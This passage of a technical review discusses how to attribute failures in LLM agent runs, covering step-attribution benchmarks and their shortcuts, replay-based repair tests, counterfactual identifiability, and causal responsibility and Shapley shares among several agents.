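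Besides position, missing reasoning text can serve as a shortcut. In *Who&When Pro*, the runs of one text-game agent, ALFAgent, include the agent's reasoning only up to the inserted error, which is a side effect of how the errors were inserted. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that naming the last step with visible reasoning is right in 310 of 311 runs, or 99.7%.

Xu and Gao also trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step without seeing the others. It found every faulty step in the ALFAgent runs and 95% of those in a second system, smolagents, where the reasoning does not stop at the error. Yet many of these errors can be recognized only by comparing the step with others. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it had not found the book. The classifier could not have compared the two steps,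 so it must have relied on the wording of the inserted errors. A judge could get a high score in the same way, without checking the step against the rest of the record.

To test whether judges use the missing reasoning as a cue, Xu and Gao filled the gap with plausible text and left the error in place. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels, which had scored at least 99.7%, lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while general-purpose judges such as GPT-4.1 lost at most 9. This shortcut therefore explains little of GPT-4.1's 58.8% on the original runs, but near-perfect scores from judges trained on such data are suspect. ReCast, which scored 91.4% on Who&When Pro, was also trained on other runs from that benchmark. It scored much lower where it was trained on separate data, though some of that gap may be because the runs were harder.

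Natural failures can reverse the ranking of methods. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes both kinds of failure, GPT-4.1 finds 50.3% of the errors, and so does a word-based classifier that sees one turn at a time.

| | Inserted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees one turn | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

Part of the difference may come from subject matter, because all the coding failures in that test have inserted errors. Still, investigators face natural failures, and the overall score would make the classifier look as good as GPT-4.1 on these. *LongRCA Bench* is closer to what investigators face because it contains 1,140 failures that agents produced on their own.

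The scoring rule also affects the results. In Aegis, another benchmark, the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scores 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%. If only the exact set counts, the scores fall to 1.5% and 20.7%.

### Whether the labeled step made a difference

Even an honest reading of the record may point to a step that did not matter. Four OpenAI models labeled the faulty step in 47 failed runs of a coding agent. Shen and colleagues tested the labels by having the agent continue many times from just before and just after each labeled step. For 66% of the labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall after the step. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers identified the step where it fell most.

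These numbers need careful interpretation because the judges had to find the first mistake, which is not necessarily the step with the largest fall in the chance of success. The measurement also compares an action with what the same agent usually does, so a habitual mistake causes only a small fall. Suppose an agent misreads a certain file 95% of the time and succeeds if and only if it reads the file correctly. Misreading the file lowers its chance of success only from 5% to zero, although correcting that one step would make the run succeed. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, but an agent may still make habitual mistakes later in a run.

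Even the two most similar judges from different model generations chose the same answer in only 21 of 57 runs. The two GPT-6 judges, which nearly always agreed with each other, reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. An apparent mistake is therefore weak evidence of what caused a failure, and readers who know that a run failed are also prone to hindsight bias. Mixing in a few successful runs, without telling the judge which they are, shows how readily it reports mistakes. This check is not enough by itself, because a human annotator reported a mistake in only 1 of the 10 successful runs, yet when the researchers tested 10 of this person's labels, 5 also showed no fall.

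In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single step accounted for at least half of the loss. Asking for one decisive step in these runs forces an arbitrary choice. Identifying a stretch of the run or several contributing factors would describe them better.

The judges also blamed edits to the code too often. Edits made up 31% of their labels but only 6% of the steps with the largest fall. When one step did stand out, it was usually one where the agent read something and drew the wrong conclusion. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest fall came no later than the agent's first edit. If a judge blames an edit or a failed test, it is worth checking what the agent had read and concluded before that.

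### What reading is good for

Reading the record takes far less work than rerunning the agent. A judge reads the record once, whereas Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations to trace the chance of success through a single run. Reading also works when nobody can run the system again, for example because web pages have changed, customers have already received their messages, or a trade cannot be undone. Liang and colleagues therefore judge searches from the frozen record alone. Their 1,243 failed runs average 73 messages each, too many for a person to study every run closely. With GPT-5.5, their method found the exact labeled step in 44.9% of runs and a step within the acceptable span in 58.7%.

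A judge's answer is most useful as a hypothesis. Liang and colleagues' system diagnosed failed searches by the model Kimi K2.6 and suggested a different way to proceed from the faulty step. When the agent resumed with this advice, it corrected 17.4% of its failures on one benchmark, which raised its overall accuracy from 34.0% to 45.1%. A second attempt without advice would probably also correct some failures, so the gain does not prove that each diagnosis was right.

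Asking for several candidate steps makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but part of the improvement comes from chance. ReCast's first choice is right in 36% of the Captain-Agent runs, and its top five include the labeled step in 78%. A single random guess is right about 13% of the time in these runs, so five different random guesses would include the labeled step in up to about 63%.

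Fuller records help judges considerably. Many logs keep only what each agent wrote, without the instructions, messages and tool results it received. In the filter example, such a log would include the research agent's conclusion that the units were model A but omit the maintenance log that contradicted it. A reader could not tell whether the agent had ignored good information or never received any. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the runs in Who&When have a gap of this kind that prevents reliable attribution.

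The TraceElephant study tested how missing information affects accuracy by removing parts of its records. With the complete record, the best reading method tested found the faulty step in 30% of runs. Removing each agent's inputs lowered this to 19%, removing the description of the system and its settings lowered it to 23%, and removing both lowered it to 17%. Accuracy at identifying the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. A company that wants to be able to investigate failures later should therefore save the exact input to every step, the tool results and each agent's configuration.

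A judge can be more accurate when it has access to a working copy of the environment. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a judge that separates agents' own errors from defects in the tasks they were given. The best of the setups its developers compared let the judge execute code and run tests. Its agreement with human labels was 0.83, compared with 0.93 between humans. On TraceElephant, letting the judge re-run the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

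## Testing a suspected step by re-running from a restored state

If a run took place in software, an investigator may be able to test a judge's answer by going back to the suspected step, changing it and seeing whether the agent then succeeds. This is a form of replay, which means restoring an earlier state of a run and letting it continue, with or without a change.

Correcting something and rerunning the whole task is a weaker test, because agents often get different results on identical tasks. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks from the beginning, unchanged. The same failure recurred in only 68% of attempts. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. A success after a correction may therefore be luck. For example, one system was asked how often it snowed in Chicago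 on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and failed because the web pages it opened lacked the data. In a rerun, it produced the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it was relying on general weather patterns.

### The procedure

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds its replay test around OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online retailer where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and email customers. In one run, an agent paid a customer the right compensation for late deliveries, sent an email that lacked required information at step 43, and declared the task finished at step 44. An investigator might suspect the email.

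The investigator first restores the state just before step 43. OpsWorld has no random events of its own, so repeating the first 42 actions from the initial state is enough. Where tools may return different results on a rerun, Luan and colleagues restart the system and feed it the recorded outputs of models and tools until it reaches the suspected step. This reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for full reruns, and the advantage grew with the number of earlier steps held fixed. For agents that operate a graphical interface, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) repeats the recorded actions and allows up to three attempts, because interface delays sometimes make the replay diverge from the original run.

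Next, the investigator checks that the restored state matches the original. Canale and Soulis require every repeated action to return the same output as in the original run, byte for byte.

The investigator then changes one thing, in this case the email. Canale and Soulis allow a single replacement action and discard its free-text explanations, so that whoever proposes the change cannot slip advice to the agent. What the replay tests also depends on whether the change affects the surroundings or only what the agent sees. Suppose an agent cancelled the wrong order, and the investigator deletes the mistake from its message history but leaves the order cancelled. The replay then tests the effect of the agent knowing about the mistake, not the effect of the mistake itself. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) recommends measuring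 the total effect by going back to before the event or by changing the history and the surroundings together.

After the change, the same agent continues on its own several times, because its later choices vary. The useful result is the share of continuations that succeed. Checking only whether any succeeded is misleading, since an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time.

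Finally, the investigator runs placebo continuations, which restore the same state but repeat the agent's original action. They show how often the run would have recovered anyway.

Repair effect = success rate with the change − success rate with the original action

Four of five continuations succeeded with a new email proposed by the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with one of five with the original email. The repair effect is therefore 80% − 20% = +60 percentage points.

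The placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action, has to start at the same step as the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked step 42 of this run as the mistake and changed a refund that had been correct. None of the five continuations succeeded, compared with 3 of 5 when the agent repeated the original refund, so the effect was −60 percentage points. The placebo probably succeeded more often from step 42 than from step 43 because the agent wrote the email again.

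### The uncertainty in five runs

Five continuations of each kind is a very small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 60-point effect runs from about 0 to +83 points. If the new email made no difference and every continuation had an even chance of success, a gain of at least 60 points would still appear in about 5% of tests. An investigator who tried twenty changes that had no effect, each with its own placebo, would have a 68% chance of seeing at least one such gain.

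If the success rates stay the same with 20 continuations of each kind, the interval narrows to between +29 and +77 points. A sensible compromise is to screen each suspected step with a few continuations, then repeat the most promising test with a larger set of new continuations.

The placebo matters more in some systems than in others. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) looked for local errors in 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of system and task. They replayed each error unchanged and then with a correction. The table shows how often the failed runs then succeeded in four of these combinations.

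| System and task | Unchanged | Corrected | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, school math problems | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

The school math runs recovered almost as often without any correction as with one, so their higher rate in the "Corrected" column doesn't show that corrections worked better on school math problems than on exam questions. Replay can also turn successes into failures. When Huang and colleagues replayed successful runs of the web research system without changing anything, only 40% succeeded again.

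### How well models choose repairs

Canale and Soulis used this procedure to compare how well 13 models diagnose failures. Each model was given the full record of a failed run, told that the run had failed, and asked to propose one replacement action at one step. The score was the repair effect over five continuations, so the comparison needed no labels.

To find failures that would persist, the researchers kept only tasks that an agent failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. They then replayed the agent's own action five times from an early point in the run and dropped any failure for which more than one replay recovered. This calibration left 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps, and 41 of them came from a single small model. The results therefore apply to persistent failures of fairly weak agents. When the researchers looked for such failures in a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash,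 210 first attempts produced only three candidates, and none passed calibration.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair effect, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval of +40 to +63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Haiku scored +47.4, which would have put it fourth.

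The placebo was essential here too, because 27.7% of continuations succeeded when the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, even though these were calibrated failures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last, although always blaming the last step works on some labeled benchmarks.

Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Some runs contain several independent mistakes, and changing one action may not correct them all. The average repair effect was +13.4 points in runs with at least three kinds of error in the final result, compared with +73.5 points in runs where an email and a refund were missing. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that the step was harmless.

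A repair can work without identifying where the failure began. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount may save the run. Canale and Soulis accept both repairs because they measure whether a correction works. An investigator who wants to find the origin of the error still has to choose one of the definitions of a decisive step and apply it to the repairs that worked.

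Diagnoses of individual failures were also unstable. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 runs twice and chose the same step in 74% of them. Its average score changed by only 3.5 points, but the repair effect for a single failure changed by 21 points on average. An investigator with one failure to explain should collect several diagnoses and test each one.

### Diagnosing a failure and preventing one

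Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could stop a failure during a run. A supervisor model monitored each run and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it took effect. The test combined the 62 failing runs with 25 successful ones, and the supervisor was not told which were which. Its score was the average repair effect over all 87 runs, minus 5 points for every run in which it intervened.

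Gemini 3.8 Flash scored +29.1, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, scored +27.5. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +18.1, the lowest of the five supervisors, although it was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards. On the same 62 failing runs, with the penalty for intervening left out, its repair effect was +45.2 points when it intervened after the run and +30.6 when it intervened live. The 95% interval for the difference is 5 to 23 points. None of the other three models tested in both roles showed a clear difference between them.

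GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, but 81% of its interventions made the agent look something up instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as the mistake, which left the agent free to make that mistake afterwards. The restriction to irreversible actions explains little of the gap, because 90% of its later diagnoses identified a step where a live supervisor could have intervened.

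### Letting the agent decide again

A repair test requires someone to propose a better action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead has the agent decide again at the suspected step, with the same model and the same information. If many of the new runs succeed, the failure was not yet inevitable when the agent reached that step.

The difficulty is that when the agent decides again at one step, it also decides again at every later step. Suppose a run has three steps, only step 2 affects the outcome, and the agent chooses wrongly there half the time.

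| Agent decides again from | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 50% |
| Step 2 | 50% |
| Step 3 | 0% |

Step 1 looks as important as step 2 only because restarting there gives the agent another chance at step 2. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which deciding again still has a statistically detectable effect, which here is step 2. With few continuations, a small effect at a late step can go undetected, so the rule selects an earlier step.

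Comparing neighboring steps avoids this problem. A restart at step 3 keeps the agent's original action at step 2, so it serves as a control for that step. The effect of step 2 is then 50% − 0% = 50 percentage points, and the effect of step 1 is 50% − 50% = 0.

So far, Shah has validated the method only on synthetic causal models, small artificial systems in which the true cause is known. In a three-step system, it found the decisive step. In another, where two errors caused a failure only in combination, it used Shapley values, a rule for dividing a joint result, and gave the errors nearly equal shares. These tests show that the calculations work when the assumptions hold, but not how often the method finds the cause when a real agent fails. The method also shares a weakness with the measurements of Shen and colleagues, because an agent that decides again will usually repeat a habitual mistake.

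### When the restored state is not the original one

In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed how a restoration can be wrong without anyone noticing. They used a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and had a fixed script choose the actions to rule out variability from a language model. At 24 points they saved a snapshot, restored it and compared the continuation with the original run. The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones, but the continuation differed in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

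The tools in the restored copies failed at different moments than in the original run because the snapshot did not include the run's position in its random number sequence. A program produces chance events, such as these failures, using numbers from a long fixed sequence set by a starting value called the seed. The original run had already used part of its sequence by the time of the snapshot, but each restored copy started the sequence again from the beginning.

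The five copies of each snapshot agreed in all 24 cases because they had all returned to the same place in the random-number sequence. Comparing copies therefore would not have revealed the fault, which shows up only in a comparison with the original run or with a run rebuilt from the start. Saving the position in the sequence made all 24 continuations match the original runs. Repeating the recorded actions from the beginning with the same seed also worked, since this uses up the same random numbers.

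Looking at final results would not have helped either, because the script retried each failed tool until it worked, so every continuation received the same final grade as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change the behavior of language-model agents.

How exact a restoration must be depends on the question. To learn how often an agent would succeed from a given point, an investigator needs continuations with fresh random numbers, and only their overall pattern has to be right. If the copies all restart the same random sequence, they encounter related tool failures, so five of them provide less information than five independent runs. To learn how this particular run would have gone, the investigator has to reproduce its chance events exactly.

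The result of a fidelity check also depends on what it compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, repeated the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and web apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and final grade. When the researchers also reset the random numbers before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the difference came from the printed expiry times of login tokens. When they left printed output out of the comparison, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets.

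A looser check accepts more runs but can miss differences that matter later. Liu and Lu found one run for which both methods of restoration passed every check and produced the same database contents. They then requested the same password reset in both versions. Both returned the same message but stored different data, because their random sequences were at different positions. In a further test, logging out also cancelled an earlier login in one version but not the other, so a later change to a playlist succeeded in only one of them. Passing a check at the end of a run therefore does not guarantee that the two versions will respond alike to a new action, such as the one a repair test introduces.

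### Why replay cannot settle every single run

If the restoration is perfect and investigators can run as many continuations as they like, they can learn how often each action succeeds from the restored state. They may still not learn whether the original run would have succeeded with a different action.

Suppose actions A and B each fail half the time, and the agent chose A and failed. A coin toss decides the result, and the coin may affect B in either of two ways.

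| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | Succeeds |
| B, if the coin affects both alike | Fails | Succeeds |
| B, if the coin affects them oppositely | Succeeds | Fails |

The run failed with A, so the coin must have come up heads. B would therefore have failed in the first case and succeeded in the second. As with the shop's order sizes, the failure rates are the same in both cases, so no experiment on separate runs can distinguish them. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable.

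In a simulator, the investigator can save the random numbers from the original run and reuse them when testing a different action. The result then depends on how a programmer mapped random numbers to outcomes, and two simulators with identical failure rates may map the same number to opposite outcomes. This mapping is a fact about the original run if that run took place in the same software, but it is an assumption if the simulator represents a real warehouse or patient.

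The success rates do set limits. Let a be the failure rate with the original action and b the failure rate with the replacement. If the original run failed, the probability that the replacement would have saved it lies between

1 − b/a and (1 − b)/a

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The lower limit is the shop's formula, 1 − 1/(risk ratio). For the two actions that each fail half the time, the range is 0 to 100%, so the experiment provides no information about the single run. In the email example, a is 80% and b is 20%, which gives a range of 75% to 100%. Replay can therefore answer the single-run question fairly well when a replacement almost always works.

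This calculation treats the failure rates as exact. With five continuations of each kind, the lower limit could fall to 0 if both rates lie at the unfavorable ends of their 95% intervals. With 20 of each and the same observed failure rates, it could fall only to 29%.

To get one number instead of a range, an investigator has to assume something about how chance enters. A popular choice is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced for this purpose. It gives each possible outcome i a score,

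score(i) = log p(i) + g(i)

where p(i) is the outcome's probability under the chosen action and g(i) is a random number from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score occurs. This rule produces every outcome with the right probability. To find out what another action would have led to, one draws random numbers that are consistent with what actually happened, keeps them, and replaces the probabilities with those of the other action. A different outcome can win only if its probability has risen relative to that of the observed one. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability.

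Because A and B have the same probabilities, the scores do not change, and the model implies that B would have failed. For the email, it gives 75%, the lower end of the range. Oberst and Sontag stress that data cannot distinguish their model from others with the same probabilities. Their assumption is reasonable when the same circumstances would make both actions fail, for example if a supplier is out of stock however the agent phrases its order. The assumption is poor in a chaotic system, where a small change alters everything that follows. The outcomes of A and B would then be practically unrelated, and B would have succeeded about half the time.

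Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the range of counterfactual probabilities across all causal models that fit the same transition probabilities. In one example, they consider what would have happened if the system had been in a different state, from which it normally moves to one of two outcomes with probabilities of 40% and 60%. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of each outcome could be anything from 0 to 100%. The Gumbel-max model gives 35% and 65%. Lally and colleagues object that the second outcome was also possible in the original run but did not occur, so its counterfactual probability should not rise above 60%. Adding this assumption and counterfactual stability narrows the ranges to exactly 40% and 60%.

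The same three researchers extended the method in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) to cases where the probabilities are estimated from limited data. They look for the fewest changes to an agent's actions that would have led to a better outcome under every causal model and every set of probabilities that fits the data. A conclusion that passes this test is much safer to rely on than one that holds only under the Gumbel-max model.

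None of these methods corrects a model that leaves out something important. Oberst and Sontag showed this with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. They hid the patients' blood sugar and diabetes from a program that learned a new treatment policy. In 10% of the cases, the resulting model predicted that a patient who had died would most likely have lived under the new policy, although that policy was worse than the original. A closer look at one of these patients showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

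Language models are an easier case because their randomness comes from a known sampling procedure. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer random numbers that could have produced a recorded text, and then generate the text that an altered model would have written with the same numbers. If the model chooses its words by the Gumbel-max rule, generating this counterfactual text needs no further assumption. How customers or suppliers would have reacted to it remains unknown.

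### Where replay is unavailable

An investigator cannot restore people to an earlier state. A customer who has received a wrong email remembers it, so sending a corrected one tests how an already annoyed customer responds. Markets cannot be restored either, because other traders have seen the agent's orders and changed their positions and expectations. A simulated market relies on assumptions about how those traders react.

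A replay connected to the live payment system will issue the refund again, so the investigator needs an isolated copy. Shah excludes tools with real side effects from his method's scope. Outside services may also respond differently the second time. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia rejected a request it had answered in the original run because it had received too many requests.

Outputs from models that another company hosts are hard to reproduce even over short periods. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to such a model, unchanged and with the same seed, and the new answer differed from the original in all four comparisons. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated requests produced the same answer as before. Running more continuations can average out this variation, but it cannot undo an update to the model. After an update, the repaired and placebo continuations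 both come from the new version. The difference between their outcomes is still a valid repair effect for that version, but it may be wrong for the version that failed. Canale and Soulis point out that models with downloadable weights do not have this problem, since anyone can keep the exact version.

A partial replay is often still possible. Suppose a trading agent placed a harmful order. An investigator who has the right version of the agent can run it repeatedly on the recorded prices up to that moment and count how often it places the same order. This shows whether the order was a typical decision or a rare slip. But if the agent does something else, the investigator cannot continue the replay with the recorded prices, because the prices after that moment include the market's reaction to the original order.

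## Dividing an outcome among several agents

Replaying a run with one action changed shows whether the outcome depended on that action. When several agents act at once, changing any one agent's action may leave the outcome the same, even though their actions together produced it.

Suppose that on one morning, trading agent A sells two units of an asset, and agents B and C sell one each. The price collapses if total sales reach three units, and the collapse costs $600,000. A real crash, such as the 2010 Flash Crash in US shares, involves far more traders and no known threshold, but this example is enough to show why dividing the loss is hard.

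### Where the but-for test fails

Without A's sale, the total would have been two and the price would not have fallen. Without B's sale, the total would have been three and the price would still have fallen, and the same is true of C's. Under the but-for test, therefore, only A is responsible. But the price would also not have fallen if neither B nor C had sold, so as a pair they mattered as much as A.

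This is a case of overdetermination, where more causes are present than are needed to produce the outcome. If all three agents had sold two units, none of them would have counted as a cause under the but-for test.

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested ways to identify the cause of losses in a simulated payment system, where messages between banks and merchants arrive late or get lost. In 70 of the simulated losses, Sharma planted two faults, either of which was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one fault at a time never identified the cause, because the other fault still produced the loss. Searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removes the loss identified it every time. The design partly explains this perfect score, since each planted pair was by construction such a set. Still, repairing pairs is a reasonable next step when every single repair fails.

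Preemption is a different problem. Suppose the agents sell in the order A, B, C. B's sale brings the total to three and the price collapses. C's sale goes through a moment later. If B had held back, C's sale would have triggered the collapse instead. Under the but-for test, neither B nor C again counts as a cause, although the record shows that B's sale triggered the collapse.

### The Halpern–Pearl account

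The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that handles both problems. It has gone through three versions, the latest from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. To apply it, an investigator

1. writes a causal model, here one variable for each agent's sale and a rule that the price collapses at three units;
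2. checks that the suspected cause and the outcome both happened;
3. looks for a change to the suspected cause that would have prevented the outcome, and may freeze any other variables at the values they actually had;
4. checks that no smaller set of actions would pass step 3.

A passes the test without any freezing. B alone fails, because A and C still sell three units between them. B and C together pass, and neither can be left out, so the pair is a cause and each is part of a cause.

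The two earlier versions also let the investigator set other variables to values they never had. B then counts as a cause by itself, because its sale would have been decisive if C had not sold. But this freedom can have strange results. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. The earlier versions count only the 17 votes for the winner as causes of the victory. If a third candidate joins the race and gets no votes, those versions also count the two votes for the loser as causes, while the 2015 version does not.

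For the preemption case, the model needs two more variables, one for whether B's sale triggers the collapse and one for whether C's does. In the actual run, C's sale did not. If we hold that fact fixed and remove B's sale, the price holds, so B is a cause. No similar test makes C a cause or part of one, because B's sale has already triggered the collapse. This result depends on the added variables, since B and C are interchangeable without them. To justify adding them, an investigator needs timestamps that show which sale came first.

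The equations alone are sometimes not enough to identify causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. The earlier versions of the definition call the antidote a cause of the survival, because it would have mattered if someone had added poison. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) repaired the definition by adding assumptions about what normally happens, which can rule out such far-fetched possibilities. These assumptions can also change the result for the sellers. If C sells one unit every morning, a reviewer may exclude the possibility that it doesn't. With this restriction, the earlier versions no longer count B as a cause, because its sale matters only if C doesn't sell.

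Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that one can show at most that a definition is useful.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no question of causation into a number. An agent's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent alone. If the agent is not a cause at all, the degree is 0. For A, no other change is needed, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. B's sale becomes decisive once C holds back, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2. The same goes for C.

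"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1.

These degrees measure how much backup a cause had, which is why Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to assess fault tolerance, where a component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure. The degrees are not shares of the outcome, since the three sellers' degrees add up to 2 and the six voters' add up to 6.

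In the preemption case, C's degree is 0, but B's depends on which imagined situations one accepts. B's degree is 1 if the investigator may consider a morning on which B holds back, C sells, and C's sale somehow fails to trigger the collapse. If that situation seems too unreasonable to consider, B's degree is 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the person holding that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Suppose B thought there was a 90% chance that A would hold back, which would have made a collapse impossible, and a 10% chance that all three would sell, which would give B a responsibility of 1/2. B's blame is then 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05.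 One can also base the calculation on what the agent should have known instead of what it believed, and legal responsibility often depends on the difference between the two.

### Shapley shares

We need to divide the $600,000 into shares that add up to the whole, and the Shapley value from game theory does this. We suppose that the agents join the market one at a time. Each agent's share is the change in the outcome when it joins, averaged over all possible joining orders.

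| Order of joining | Agent that brings sales to three |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A is decisive in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. The shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, or $400,000, $100,000 and $100,000. In general, with n agents, agent i's share is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

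where S runs over all groups of agents that do not include i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the outcome when only that group acts.

A sold half of the units but gets two-thirds of the loss, because the threshold makes a large sale more likely to be decisive. If the loss had grown in proportion to sales, the shares would have been 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The orders in the table are used only for averaging and are unrelated to the order of events, so C gets 1/6 even if its sale came after the collapse.

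The main argument for this method is a theorem that the economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985, which Triantafyllou and colleagues apply to effects that pass through several agents. The Shapley value is the only division with four properties:

- The shares add up to the total.
- An agent that contributes nothing gets nothing.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal shares.
- An agent's share depends only on the differences it makes when it joins a group, and does not fall if those differences increase.

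Each of the three measures suits a different purpose. A risk manager can use the but-for test to find which single order would have been worth blocking. The degree of responsibility measures how close each agent came to being decisive, and the Shapley value can be used to split a bill. None of them gives an agent's correct share of the collapse, because the first two do not divide anything and the Shapley value averages over situations that mostly never occurred, such as a morning on which only A and B sold.

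### When later agents react to earlier ones

So far, no agent's sale has depended on another's. Suppose instead that C copies B and sells only if B has sold. Without B's sale, C would not have sold, and the total would have been two, so B now passes the but-for test. An investigator who removes B's sale from the record but leaves C's in place would get a total of three and wrongly conclude that B made no difference. If C follows this rule in the Shapley calculation, the shares become 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and nothing for C.

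The Halpern–Pearl account can give the wrong answer here because it allows the investigator to hold other agents' actions fixed. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) describe a bodyguard who puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If we hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard never had any control over the outcome.

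Their definition therefore accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined run. Otherwise, the action counts only as a background condition. The definition also rules out any combination of cause and background conditions that is larger than necessary. The assassin's action is enough to explain the death, so the definition excludes the bodyguard's.

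They also found that an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by following a worse policy. Suppose A sells its two units at ten o'clock, but would otherwise have sold them at eleven. Preventing the collapse now takes two changes to A's behavior, so the formula gives A a degree of 1/2. Without this fallback, A's degree would be 1. The paper's alternative does not count an agent's own fallback actions, so A's degree is 1 in both cases.

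In a simulated card game between two teams of two, correcting the causes that the older definitions had misclassified changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112% in the most extreme games, depending on the formula. There were also many causes to choose from: one drawn game of only five rounds had 19 different minimal sets of changes that would have let the team win.

### Separating effects that pass through other agents

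A reviewer may also want to know how much of an action's effect came through other agents' reactions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that recommends treatments to a clinician, who can override them. A different recommendation might have saved the patient only because the clinician would have overridden it, in which case the better outcome would be weak evidence of that recommendation's quality.

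The method compares three versions of events. In the first, the agent takes the alternative action and everyone reacts. The second is what actually happened. In the third, the agent takes its original action, the selected agents act as they do in the first version, and everyone else acts as in the second. The difference in outcome between the third version and the second is the effect that passes through the selected agents.

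The table applies this to B's sale when C copies B. A sells two units throughout. The last row adds a comparison in which B does not sell but C still does.

| Version | B sells | C sells | Total | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B holds back and C reacts | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 2. What happened | 1 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 3. B sells, C acts as in version 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 4. B holds back, C acts as in version 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

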